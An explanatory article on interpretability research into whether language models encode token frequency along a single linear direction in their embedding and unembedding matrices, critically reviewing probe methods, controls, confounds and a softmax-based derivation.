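# How language models encode token frequency: whether rare and common tokens lie along one direction

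## Tokens, embeddings and what it means for a property to be a direction

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single character. For every token in its vocabulary, the model stores a vector, which is a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The vector holds information about the token's meaning and grammar, and about how often the token occurred in the training text. A weighted sum of these numbers, using suitable weights that are the same for every token, comes close to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Geometrically, rare and common tokens lie towards opposite ends of a single direction.

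In many models, researchers have found a direction that separates rare tokens from common ones. It is less clear what this direction does, if anything. A sceptical reading is that vectors at the rare end merely lack whatever training adds to the vectors of tokens that occur in the training data.

### How unevenly tokens occur

A separate program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. According to *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026), a vocabulary typically holds 30,000 to 130,000 tokens, and each token's vector typically has 768 to 8,192 dimensions. Because there are far more tokens than dimensions, any information about frequency has to share those dimensions with everything else the vectors encode.

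Some tokens are used far more often than others. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, had models predict the next token for 50,000 Wikipedia passages, and "the" and "a" made up 7.5% of the correct answers. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found that the 2,500 most frequent words cover 74.4% of FineWeb-Edu and 75.5% of OpenWebText, two large collections of web text. Nearly all of those words are single tokens in a modern vocabulary. *SuperBPE* (2025), a paper on tokenizer design, reports that 57% of a standard vocabulary is enough to encode 99% of the data, so the other 43% of the tokens are needed only for the remaining 1%. Larger vocabularies make the imbalance greater. Kim tried sizes from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. The common words already had their own tokens at the smallest size,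 so the larger vocabularies added mostly rare ones.

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law: a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the thousandth most common word occurs about a thousandth as often as the most common one. The unigram distribution assigns each token a probability based only on its overall frequency, ignoring context.

This is why almost everyone who studies token frequency works with its logarithm. If a formula were fitted to raw counts, a handful of tokens like "the" would determine the fit, and the difference between a token with ten occurrences and one with ten thousand would hardly affect it. On a log scale, every tenfold increase counts the same. A second reason for using log frequency comes from the way a model turns scores into probabilities.

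### One token on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, on a Wikipedia article about the Fourier transform that contains the words "musical chord into the". When the model reaches "chord", it looks up that token's row in a large table, the embedding matrix. This row, the token's embedding, becomes the first hidden state at that position. Each layer then adds to the hidden state, partly by drawing on earlier positions (attention) and partly by transforming what is already there.

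After the last layer comes the prediction. Every token in the vocabulary has a second vector, its unembedding, and the model multiplies the final hidden state with each of these in turn, number by number, and sums. The result is the token's logit, a raw score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(logit(i)) / Σ exp(logit(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

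Taking logarithms of both sides shows that each logit equals the log of the token's probability plus a constant shared by all tokens. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) uses this relation to reconstruct an "average" hidden state from word frequencies. If two tokens' probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand, their logits must differ by 6.9, the natural logarithm of a thousand. The output layer operates on a log scale, so a model that had no context and fell back on the unigram distribution would have to produce log frequencies as its logits.

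Lys and colleagues also decoded the hidden state after each layer, as if that layer were the last. At the position of "chord", the nearest token was "chord" through layer 9 and "chords" at layer 10. It was then "itself", which has no obvious connection to the text, through layer 17, and "into", the token that follows, from layer 18 on. Over 1,000 sequences, the change from the token read to the token predicted came at around layer 17 of 26. A Llama and a Mistral model showed a similar change at other depths. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer for the study and found that the change was abrupt. The token at the preceding position could still be decoded fairly well up to layer 10, but over the last two layers information about the next token replaced much of that information.

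At each position in a text, "token frequency" can mean the frequency of the input token or of the target, the token the model is trained to predict. Over a whole corpus the two counts nearly coincide, because every token in a sequence except the last serves as an input and nearly every one also serves as a target, as *Probability Signature* (2025) points out. At a given position, though, the two frequencies can differ widely. One token might be "chord", a fairly rare word, and the other "into", a common one, so a hidden state that tracks the frequency of the first behaves quite differently from one that tracks the second. Macocco and colleagues' result concerns predicted tokens and the last layer. They contrast it with a 2022 finding by Puccetti and colleagues about BERT, an older model that fills in gaps in a text. In BERT, unusually large hidden-state values were associated with the frequency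 of the input token, and the association weakened in later layers.

### Tied and separate weights

Some models have tied weights, meaning that they use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so a token has the same vector in both. GPT-2, Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 have tied weights, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 keep two matrices (*Kronecker Embeddings*, 2026; Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, 2026). Tying is mostly a way to save parameters, and the saving is proportionally larger in small models. In Pythia, which keeps separate matrices, the two matrices make up 73.4% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter version but only 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version.

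With separate weights, a token's two vectors have little in common when compared directly. Lopardo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between them in OLMo-1B (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) and got an average of 0.012. The best linear map from one set of vectors to the other raised this to 0.574, so the two sets hold related information arranged differently. The frequency direction in such a model's embeddings may therefore differ from the one in its unembeddings, and researchers have to fit the two separately.

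In tied models, the single matrix was more similar to the output table of a comparable model with separate weights (0.719, again after a linear map) than to that model's input table (0.525). If frequency can be read from a tied matrix, it is therefore more likely to come from the matrix's role in predicting tokens, and finding it there is only weak evidence about what information is needed to process the input.

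### Directions, probes and a toy vocabulary

Interpretability researchers often use "feature" for a property that corresponds to a direction in a model's vector space, so that moving any vector in that direction steadily increases the property's value. Whether a property corresponds to a direction has to be tested. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list cases where this fails, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They argue that such a claim is definite only if researchers specify the model, the place in the model, the property and the data. For frequency, the data include the corpus in which the tokens were counted.

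The standard tool is the linear probe, a linear regression or classifier fitted to the model's vectors. Here is an invented vocabulary of four tokens, each with a vector of two numbers.

| Token | Count | Log₁₀ of count | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10,000,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| into | 100,000 | 5 | 1 | −2 |
| chord | 1,000 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| hedgehog | 10 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

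Fitting a probe for log frequency means finding the weights that best predict the third column from the last two. The best prediction is 4 + 2 × (first number) + 0.5 × (second number), which matches the column's values of 7, 5, 3 and 1 exactly. The weights (2, 0.5) give the frequency direction in this two-dimensional space, which is mostly sideways and slightly up.

Two related measures describe how good a fit is. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that the formula accounts for, and in a simple regression it is the square of r. The first number alone correlates with log frequency at r = 0.89, for an R² of 0.80, and the second alone at r = 0.45, for an R² of 0.20. An informal 2024 survey of 20 models found an r of about 0.9 for most of them. An r of 0.9 means an R² of 0.81, which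 leaves 19% of the variation unaccounted for. If log₁₀ frequencies had a standard deviation of 1, the typical error would then be 0.44, which is a factor of 2.7 in the actual count. By comparison, *Length-MAX Tokenizer for Language Models* (2025) reports an R² of 0.941 for its tokens on the straight line that Zipf's law predicts between log frequency and log rank.

The perfect fit in the table means little, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can get close to almost any four points. The problem is smaller with a real vocabulary, but with 50,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a regression on pure noise would still give an R² of about 0.08. Careful researchers therefore test the probe on tokens that were not used to fit it.

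People also use principal components for this purpose. These are the perpendicular axes of a set of vectors, ordered by how much of the spread each captures, and they are calculated without using frequency. In the toy table, the top component is the second number, which captures 80% of the spread but is the poorer guide to frequency. When the top component of a real model's vectors does follow frequency, that is an empirical finding about the model, because nothing in the calculation guarantees it.

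In the table, a tenfold rise in frequency goes with an average shift of (0.4, 0.4) in the vector, an arrow at 45 degrees. The probe reads along (2, 0.5), at 14 degrees. The directions differ because the probe has to give less weight to the second number, which varies a great deal for reasons unrelated to frequency. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes the general point that the vector that writes a feature into a hidden state can differ from the vector that reads it out. Reading requires only that a feature's probe vector be nearly perpendicular to the vectors that write the *other* features. So a direction that is excellent for reading frequency may be a poor one along which to shift the hidden state to change the frequency it encodes.

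### Readable, used, or really frequency

The statement that a model "represents token frequency" can mean three things. The weakest is that a linear formula can recover frequency from the token vectors. A probe that predicts frequency well for tokens it was not trained on is enough to show this.

Calling a property a direction may mean that the model uses that direction. A probe cannot show this, however well it scores, because the vectors might contain the information without any later computation depending on it. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates the presence of information with its use. Evidence of use has to come from changing the model's internal state, either by adding a vector to a hidden state (steering) or by setting part of the model to zero or to its average (ablation), and then checking whether the output shifts towards more common or rarer tokens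 as the claim predicts.

Or it may mean that the direction represents frequency itself, rather than another property that correlates with it. The most common words are mostly function words like "the" and "of". Gong, He and colleagues (2018) counted rare words in two corpora in *FRAGE* and found that most are nouns and about one in ten has a hyphen. A direction that separated function words from nouns would therefore correlate with frequency without representing it.

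Researchers can misidentify the property that a direction encodes. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), as described by Lee and colleagues, studied a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. The network had a clean linear variable, but it tracked which player owned the disc rather than the disc's colour. A correlation of 0.9 with log frequency is a much stronger result than those first probes gave, but the direction could still encode a related property instead of frequency.

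### Word vectors before language models

The connection between word frequency and the geometry of word vectors was known before today's language models. In the 2010s, the usual word vectors came from word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) examined several sets of these vectors and found that all the vectors in a set shared a large common component, a phenomenon now known as anisotropy. After subtracting it, Mu and Viswanath found that about ten of the 300 principal components dominated the rest. When they plotted words by the top two, word frequency varied visibly across the plot, though they gave no other evidence for this pattern.

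They then deleted the common component and the top two or three principal components, and the vectors mostly agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. For GloVe, the score on a test of rare words rose from 46.4 to 52.0, though on one small older test it fell from 77.0 to 74.4. The deleted components evidently interfered with how the vectors represented meaning, but this doesn't show that they encode only frequency.

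Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2018, in word2vec and in the word vectors of a translation transformer. They called the most frequent 20% of words popular and the rest rare, and the two groups occupied different regions. In the word2vec space, the neighbours of "Peking" included "quickest" and "multicellular", while "Beijing" was far away. They also report that more than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were themselves rare. But 80% of the vocabulary was rare by definition, so about 80% of neighbours drawn at random would also be rare. That makes the 90% figure weaker evidence than the odd neighbours and the plots.

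Their remedy was to train each model alongside a second, small network that classified words as rare or popular from their vectors, and to reward the model when the classifier was wrong. In the language-modelling and translation experiments, the classifier was a logistic regression, in effect a linear probe for frequency. The models did better at their tasks with this training. This counts against the idea that a network needs frequency to be linearly readable from its word vectors, although those models may have kept the information somewhere else.

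Without such pressure, training seems to have the opposite effect. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) found that in Pythia-12B, a language model from 2023, the embeddings of words with similar frequency ranks kept moving closer together long after their match with meaning and grammar had levelled off, around 15% of the way through training.

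## Reading token frequency from the embedding matrix with a linear probe

Papadimitriou and Prince measured distances between word vectors, but words can cluster by frequency without a single direction running from rare to common. Finding such a direction requires a probe, and the informal 2024 survey of 20 models fitted one to each model's token vectors. Anyone can repeat the procedure on a model with public weights.

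### From token counts to a direction

1. Obtain the model's training text. Few developers release theirs, so the survey used OpenWebText, a public collection of English web pages, as a stand-in.
2. Split the text with the model's own tokenizer and count how often each token in the vocabulary occurs. Add one to every count, because zero has no logarithm, and take the base-10 logarithm.
3. Compute the principal components of the embedding matrix and express every token vector in terms of them. All the components stay in at this stage, so the step only rotates the axes.
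4. Test each component separately, with a regression between the tokens' positions along it and their log counts. Each regression yields a p-value, the probability that unrelated numbers would line up at least as well.
5. Keep the components whose p-value is at most 0.05 divided by the number of components.
6. Fit a final regression that predicts log counts from all the surviving components together.
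7. Multiply each surviving component by its weight in the final regression and add them up. The sum is the frequency direction.

The division in step 5 is a Bonferroni correction, a standard way to limit false positives when running many tests. GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers per vector, so there are 768 components to test. At a cutoff of 0.05, about 38 of them would pass by chance even if the vectors held no information about frequency. Dividing the cutoff by 768 reduces the chance of even one false positive to about 5%.

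The procedure is simpler than it looks. Principal components are uncorrelated with each other across the vocabulary, so each one gets the same weight in the final regression as it would get alone, and the squared correlations add up:

R² = r₁² + r₂² + … + r_k²

If every component passed step 5, the result would be identical to an ordinary regression on the raw embedding matrix. With a large vocabulary, even very weak components pass. For GPT-2 Small, a component passes once its correlation with log frequency exceeds 0.018, which means it accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in log frequency. An R² of 0.81 could therefore come from a few strong components or from several hundred weak ones. In the second case, a weighted sum would still recover frequency, but frequency wouldn't be a prominent axis of the space, as it seemed to be in Mu and Viswanath's plots of older word vectors.

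### Results across 20 models

Eighteen of the models were open releases from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, Google and Microsoft, or variants of those releases. The survey's author trained the other two. The models ranged from 10 million to 70 billion parameters and included base models, code models and instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests. In most of the models, the correlation between a token's position along the fitted direction and its log frequency was about 0.9.

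This was true of embeddings as well as unembeddings. In some cases the embeddings gave the higher correlation, although the author had expected the opposite.

The lowest correlations came from CodeGemma, Google's version of its Gemma models for programming. The author attributes this to CodeGemma's training data resembling OpenWebText less than the other models' data did. The same may apply, to a lesser extent, to the ordinary Gemma models, because they were trained on more non-English text, which OpenWebText excludes. This is plausible, and for CodeGemma it could easily be tested by counting tokens in a public collection of code instead, refitting the probe and checking whether the correlation rises towards 0.9.

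### What a stand-in corpus does to the correlation

Suppose that the stand-in's log counts differ from the true ones by random errors that have nothing to do with the token vectors. Then

observed r = true r × (correlation between stand-in and true log counts).

If the two sets of log counts correlate at 0.95, a true correlation of 0.95 will be measured as 0.90. In that case, the models encode frequency better than the survey's figures suggest.

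Errors from using OpenWebText counts in place of the model's training counts are unlikely to be random. Russian and Chinese tokens hardly ever occur in OpenWebText but may occur billions of times in a multilingual model's training data. Token vectors probably also differ by language. A probe fitted to OpenWebText counts would then gain accuracy by placing all Russian tokens at the rare end, so part of its "frequency direction" would separate English from other languages. This would raise the probe's correlation with OpenWebText frequency but might lower its correlation with the model's actual training frequency.

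The choice of corpus can change even the sign of a weak correlation with token frequency. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) examined tokens whose vectors are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. For one measure of similarity in Pythia, the rank correlation between this neighbour count and token frequency was −0.07 when the frequencies came from a sample of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and 0.29 when they came from BookCorpus, a collection of books. A correlation of 0.9 wouldn't change sign so easily, but its exact size, and the ranking of models by it, could well depend on the corpus.

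In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) handled the same problem more carefully for current models. They counted tokens in 540 megabytes of public text from 40 domains and 33 languages, then combined the counts under six guesses about the make-up of the training data. One group of tokens stands for single bytes of characters that the vocabulary lacks. In Qwen3.8, a recent Chinese model, this group made up from 0.15% to 0.66% of all tokens, depending on the guess. Its share varied far more between languages, from 0.003% in Russian text to 45% in Amharic. For tokens like these, a frequency taken from English web pages is a very poor estimate of their frequency in training.

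### The test on 65 characters

The survey's author needed true training counts to test whether the direction measures training frequency, so he or she trained two small models on Shakespeare, one with tied weights and one with separate weights. Both were trained with nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact public codebase. The text, Tiny Shakespeare, is 1,115,394 characters long, according to *Char-level GPT trained on Tiny Shakespeare*, which describes another small model that uses it. This experiment produced the highest correlation in the survey, and the author took it as general confirmation that the direction measures training frequency.

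The correlation is much weaker evidence than it appears. Both models treat every character as a token, and sosier's model card, *nanoGPT*, lists an embedding matrix with 65 rows and 384 columns. A linear regression with 384 weights can fit any 65 values exactly, so a regression on the full matrix would give a perfect correlation for the true counts, shuffled counts or random numbers.

The cutoff in step 5 is all that stands between the procedure and this trivial result. How much work it has to do depends on the size of the vocabulary relative to the width of the vectors:

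| Model | Tokens | Numbers per vector | R² from pure noise, using all components | Correlation a component needs to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 50,257 | 768 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 8,192 | 0.064 | 0.013 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 8,192 | 0.26 | 0.025 |
| Shakespeare models | 65 | 384 | 1 | 0.46 |

With 65 tokens, a component needs a correlation of about 0.46 to pass the strict cutoff. The square of that is 0.21, and the squared correlations can't add up to more than 1, so at most four components can pass. With shuffled counts, the chance that any would pass is below 1%. So if the Shakespeare result used the strict cutoff, it is not merely an artefact of having too many weights.

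However, the procedure allows a looser cutoff where the strict one removes too much. With so few tokens, about three components would pass a plain 0.05 cutoff on shuffled counts, and together they would produce a correlation of roughly 0.5 by chance.

The surviving components may also encode letter case rather than frequency. The 65 characters are 26 lower-case letters, 26 capitals and 13 others, mostly punctuation. Distinguishing capitals from lower-case letters should help a model predict text, because capitals open sentences and the names of speakers. Lower-case letters are also far more common, so a direction for letter case would correlate well with log frequency. With only 65 tokens, it's hard to separate case from frequency. The two rarest characters, which occur only once or twice, were also large outliers, so the fit was poor at the lowest frequencies.

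### Controls the survey did not run

The survey's main safeguards, apart from the strict cutoff, are its range of models and the Shakespeare test. It reports no results on held-out tokens or shuffled counts, and no check for other properties that correlate with frequency.

Shuffled counts are the classic control for a probe. Hewitt and Liang proposed giving the probe random labels to see how much it can learn without help from the model. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in training data, states the now common view that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a stated control. Omitting this control is probably harmless for the survey's large models. If one shuffled GPT-2's counts and reran the procedure, usually no component would pass, so there would be no direction to report.

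Testing the probe on held-out tokens matters more, at least for wide models with small vocabularies. In GPT-2 Small, an R² of 0.81 (a correlation of 0.9) on the tokens used for fitting should fall to about 0.80 on new ones. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 70B, it would fall to roughly 0.66 if the probe used all components. Correlations near 0.9 in models of very different shapes are therefore not quite comparable.

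Another option is to fit the same probe to an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but not measurably better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even a random network's hidden states depend on the words it reads, and those words indicate the sentiment. The rows of an untrained embedding matrix, however, are random numbers with no connection to the tokens. A probe should not be able to predict token frequency from them, so any success after training has to come from training.

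None of these controls addresses confounds, which seem to deserve the most attention. Short tokens are more common than long ones, and tokens that begin with a space, which marks the start of a word, differ in frequency from the same letters inside a word. Frequency also varies with script, language and grammar. Papadimitriou and Prince concede that they can't tell whether their own results reflect frequency or the difference between function words and other words. A probe could predict frequency well from these properties combined.

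A decent correlation with token frequency is easy to get, even from the order of the vocabulary, which doesn't depend on a language model. GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. Tokens are numbered in the order of these merges, so low numbers tend to go to common tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compared GPT-2's token numbers with counts from 9.04 billion tokens of OpenWebText and found a rank correlation of −0.725.

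The model never reads token numbers, so merge order can't shape the vectors directly. Merge order is still a useful benchmark because it disagrees with token counts for some tokens. " practition" is number 17,629 out of 50,257, which suggests a fairly common token. But it is in the vocabulary mainly as a building block for " practitioner", and it rarely occurs by itself. It is on a well-known list of 141 GPT-2 glitch tokens, many of which never occur in OpenWebText. A probe that tracks counts should put such tokens at the rare end. The survey reports, from a first look, that the lowest-scoring tokens matched the known glitch tokens well, which suggests that the probe tracks counts rather than merge order. This evidence would be more convincing if the probe had been fitted without those tokens.

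A fuller test would predict log frequency from length, leading space, script, part of speech and token number, then measure how much adding the token vectors improves the prediction. Another test would compare only tokens that match on all of these features, such as six-letter English nouns with a leading space, and check whether the direction still sorts them by count.

### Tests on other models and with better counts

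*GPT2 is unigram-ist*, a blog post from June 2024, looked for a single hidden state that would make the model predict the unigram distribution. This is a vector x for which softmax(Wx) matches the token frequencies, where W is the unembedding matrix. Finding x is a form of linear probing, since each token's logit is the sum of the numbers in its row of W, weighted by x. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* gets its average hidden state in much the same way, multiplying the log frequencies by the pseudo-inverse of the unembedding matrix to get the least-squares solution in one step.

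The blog post includes the untrained control that the survey lacks. It uses Stanford's replications of GPT-2, which have checkpoints saved throughout training. For the medium-sized model, the KL divergence between the fitted and actual distributions (0 for a perfect match) was 7.78 before training, 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.08 after 400,000. For the small model, it was 11.42, 0.15 and 0.07 at the same points. So the models learn this information during training, most of it in the first 100 steps.

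The post also reports that the fit overestimates the frequency of very rare tokens, as if the model had put them all into one bin. This finding is less secure, because some of the apparent overestimation may be error in the token counts. The counts came from 2,000 OpenWebText documents. The post puts these at about a billion tokens, but that would be half a million tokens per web page, and two million in total is more realistic. In a sample of that size, many of the 50,257 tokens would occur once or not at all, and the post gave the missing ones a small artificial count.

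More recently, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicted the log training frequency of the current token from the full hidden state in Pythia models. The scores were between 0.915 and 0.926 for models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, where 1 would be perfect. These scores are similar to the survey's correlations, but a probe on the embedding matrix is a harder test of whether frequency lies along a line, because it gives " the" and " hedgehog" equal weight. In running text, a few thousand common tokens account for most positions, so a probe can do well by learning their frequencies one by one, unless the researchers test it on different vocabulary tokens from those used to fit it.

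Pythia would be a good model family for running the survey's procedure properly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counted every token in the roughly 300 billion on which EleutherAI trained the standard Pythia models. Of the 50,277 entries in the vocabulary, 50,063 occur at least once. The counts were for a study of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, so the paper grouped tokens by frequency, tracked word boundaries and listed the remaining confounds. With such data, one could drop the stand-in corpus and control for several confounds at once. Papadimitriou and Prince studied Pythia and OLMo, whose training data are public, but took their word counts from another web corpus, C4, because counting takes a lot of computation. They also left out tokens that are only parts of words.

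*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the right design, although it studies facts rather than single tokens. It used a regression to predict how often terms such as "The Beatles" occur in OLMo-7B's training data, based on how well a linear function approximates the model's step from a subject ("John Lennon") to the matching object ("The Beatles"). The evaluation held out each type of relation in turn and found that these linear measures contained information about frequency beyond that in the model's output probabilities. The regression also transferred to a second model without using any counts from that model's training data. But it was a random forest, a combination of 100 decision trees, so its success doesn't show that frequency lies along a line. There is also a comparison of OLMo's token vectors with true training counts,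 which is mainly relevant to the rare end of the direction.

### What "universal" can mean

The survey's author concluded that language models learn this feature universally. The survey supports this in the modest sense that every model tested had a direction from which a fitted probe could read frequency. But there were fewer than 18 independent cases, because an instruction-tuned model starts with its base model's token vectors, and CodeGemma started from Gemma. All of the models are also transformers trained to predict the next token, mostly on web text and code.

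Evidence on the length of embedding vectors suggests that frequency does not shape them in the same way in every model. In GPT-2, rare tokens tend to have longer vectors. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count in OpenWebText and the variance of the numbers in its embedding, which largely determines the vector's length. In Qwen3.8-27B, Zhang and colleagues found that length grows with frequency over much of the range, then declines. The model's vocabulary also has 243 padding rows that no text can use, and their typical length is 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens.

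Zhang and colleagues used this curve to estimate how often a token had occurred in training, taking the median known frequency of ordinary tokens with nearly the same vector length. For the single-byte tokens, the estimate was within a factor of four of their corpus count in Qwen3.8-27B and within about 12% in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. In the other two models, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B, the curve bends back earlier, which makes the method less useful. They recommend the method only for order-of-magnitude estimates, with a separate curve for each model. Lopardo and colleagues saw a similar bend at around 10,000 occurrences in OLMo-1B early in training, but only in the output and tied matrices. The lengths of the separate input embeddings had barely changed from their starting values.

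A model may not have a readable frequency direction, since Gong and colleagues could train models to hide it. The mix of training data may also matter. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) compared how much token vectors still moved between checkpoints in Pythia, SmolLM2 and EuroBERT. It notes that EuroBERT's developers sampled their data to represent languages evenly. Frequencies from an English corpus would be a particularly poor guide to how often such a model saw each token in training.

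A frequency direction is unsurprising in unembeddings, because the model has to use these vectors to produce common tokens more often than rare ones. When a model has separate embedding and unembedding weights, its embeddings don't serve this purpose, but the survey found a correlation of about 0.9 in those embeddings too.

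## Why the output layer encodes log frequency

In most models, the logits at a given position differ between tokens only because their unembeddings differ. In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) derived what this implies for common and rare tokens, without assuming anything about the layers below the output.

### From the softmax to a direction

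Let u(w) be the unembedding of token w, and h(x) the final hidden state in context x. The softmax gives

p(w|x) = exp(u(w) · h(x)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(u(v) · h(x)) over every token v in the vocabulary.

Taking the negative natural logarithm turns the division into a sum:

−log p(w|x) = −u(w) · h(x) + log Z(x).

Now average both sides over many contexts. The unembedding is the same in all of them, so only the hidden state needs averaging:

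average of −log p(w|x) = −u(w) · h̄ + B,

where h̄ is the mean hidden state and B is the average of log Z(x). Everything up to this point is exact. The last step replaces the average of the logs with the log of the average:

−log p̄(w) ≈ −u(w) · h̄ + B,

where p̄(w) is the average probability that the model gives to token w. If these averages are close to the tokens' actual frequencies, log frequency is a linear function of the unembedding, and the frequency direction is the mean hidden state.

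For example, the probe for the toy vocabulary of "the", "into", "chord" and "hedgehog" had the weights (2, 0.5) for base-10 logs, which become (4.6, 1.15) for natural logs. If a model's final hidden state were (4.6, 1.15) in every context, the four logits would be 6.9, 2.3, −2.3 and −6.9, and the softmax would turn them into probabilities of about 99%, 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%. These are the tokens' shares of the total count, so here the hidden state and the frequency direction are the same vector. In a real model the hidden state changes with the context, and only its average corresponds to the frequency direction.

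### Where the approximations strain

The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs, and for some tokens it is much larger. If a token has a probability of 0.9 in 1% of contexts and one in a million in the rest, its average probability is about 0.009, which has a log of −4.7, but the average of its log probabilities is −13.7. The gap of 9 corresponds to a factor of about 8,000 in probability. A token like " Angeles", which is near certain after " Los" and unlikely almost anywhere else, probably behaves somewhat like this. For a token with a probability of 0.1 in half of all contexts and 0.01 in the other half, the two figures are −2.9 and −3.5, close enough for one to approximate the other.

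The constant B would absorb a gap that was the same size for every token, so only differences in the gap between tokens cause problems. If a token's log probability follows a bell curve across contexts, the gap is half the variance. A standard deviation of 2 then gives a gap of 2, and a standard deviation of 4 gives a gap of 8.

In an appendix, Cho and colleagues show that this error is at most the token's average probability minus its lowest, divided by its lowest. For the token in the example, this limit is about 9,000, while the true error is 9, so the limit guarantees very little. Their case rests mainly on plots showing that the probabilities of sample tokens stay fairly concentrated. They concede that unlikely tokens have more widely spread probabilities, and their regressions predict these tokens less accurately.

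They also list a second approximation, that B doesn't depend on u(w). It does, because the token's own vector appears in one of the terms of Z(x). This doesn't affect comparisons between tokens within a finished model, where B is the same for all of them. It matters only if someone changes a token's vector and assumes that B stays constant, as Cho and colleagues do when they edit weights to make chosen tokens more or less likely.

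All of this concerns the model's average predictions, and applying it to token frequency requires assuming that those averages match the token frequencies in the text. Training pushes them together, since a model that gave "the" too little probability overall could lower its loss by raising that probability everywhere. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, compared the average predictions with the token frequencies for four sizes of GPT-2 and found a KL divergence of only 0.14 for each.

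### The regressions

To test the derivation, Cho and colleagues ran 8,192 Wikipedia passages through several models and averaged each token's predicted probability over all positions. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the negative log of this average from the token's vector. The table gives the adjusted R², which corrects for the number of weights in the regression.

| Model | Parameters | Unembeddings | Separate embeddings | Random targets |
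|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 137 million | 0.892 | (tied) | 0.001 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 0.893 | (tied) | 0.000 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 0.856 | 0.814 | 0.001 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.000 |

The last column is the kind of control that the 20-model survey left out, and its results are as expected. An R² of 0.892 means a correlation of 0.94, a little above the survey's typical 0.9. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the survey counted tokens in a stand-in corpus, which can lower the correlation, while Cho and colleagues used each model's own predictions. Their regressions are therefore a cleaner test of the derivation but provide less evidence about training counts.

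The derivation doesn't cover input embeddings that are separate from the output layer. GPT-J's drop from 0.882 to 0.658 looks consistent with the output layer being the main source of frequency information, but Pythia's 0.814 doesn't. Some other part of training must put frequency in the input embeddings. *Probability Signature* offers one candidate, which is that updates to a token's embedding scale with how often the token occurs in the input.

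If the derivation holds, the frequency direction should also be the direction of the mean hidden state. Cho and colleagues report how well their regressions fit but don't compare the fitted direction with the measured mean. Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, comes closer to testing this, but in a small recurrent network rather than a transformer. The network carries one state vector from token to token and updates it at each step. The mean of this vector has a length of 107, compared with about 132 for a typical state, so most of the state is the same whatever the text. When Wang passed the mean through the output layer, the top ten tokens were the vocabulary's most frequent function tokens, including the comma, " and" and " the". The average of all token embeddings, decoded the same way, produced none of these ten.

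Over the whole vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, however, the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with training frequency. A fitted probe usually does much better, probably because the mean hidden state gives the average of the logs rather than the log of the average, and a regression can adjust its direction to compensate for some of the differences between tokens. The best frequency probe is therefore related to the mean hidden state but need not be the same vector.

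### A few strong components, and some weak ones

Cho and colleagues also checked each principal component of the unembedding matrix separately. The great majority of components hardly correlated with average probability, and almost all of the ones that correlated strongly were among the top few. So frequency is a prominent axis in these models, and the high R² doesn't come from hundreds of weak components. The pattern was weakest in GPT-2 XL.

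Cho and colleagues couldn't explain this concentration, but the derivation partly does. Log frequencies cover a wide range, and the products u(w) · h̄ must cover the same range. Unless the mean hidden state is very long, the unembeddings must spread out widely along its direction, which is therefore likely to fall mostly within the top principal components.

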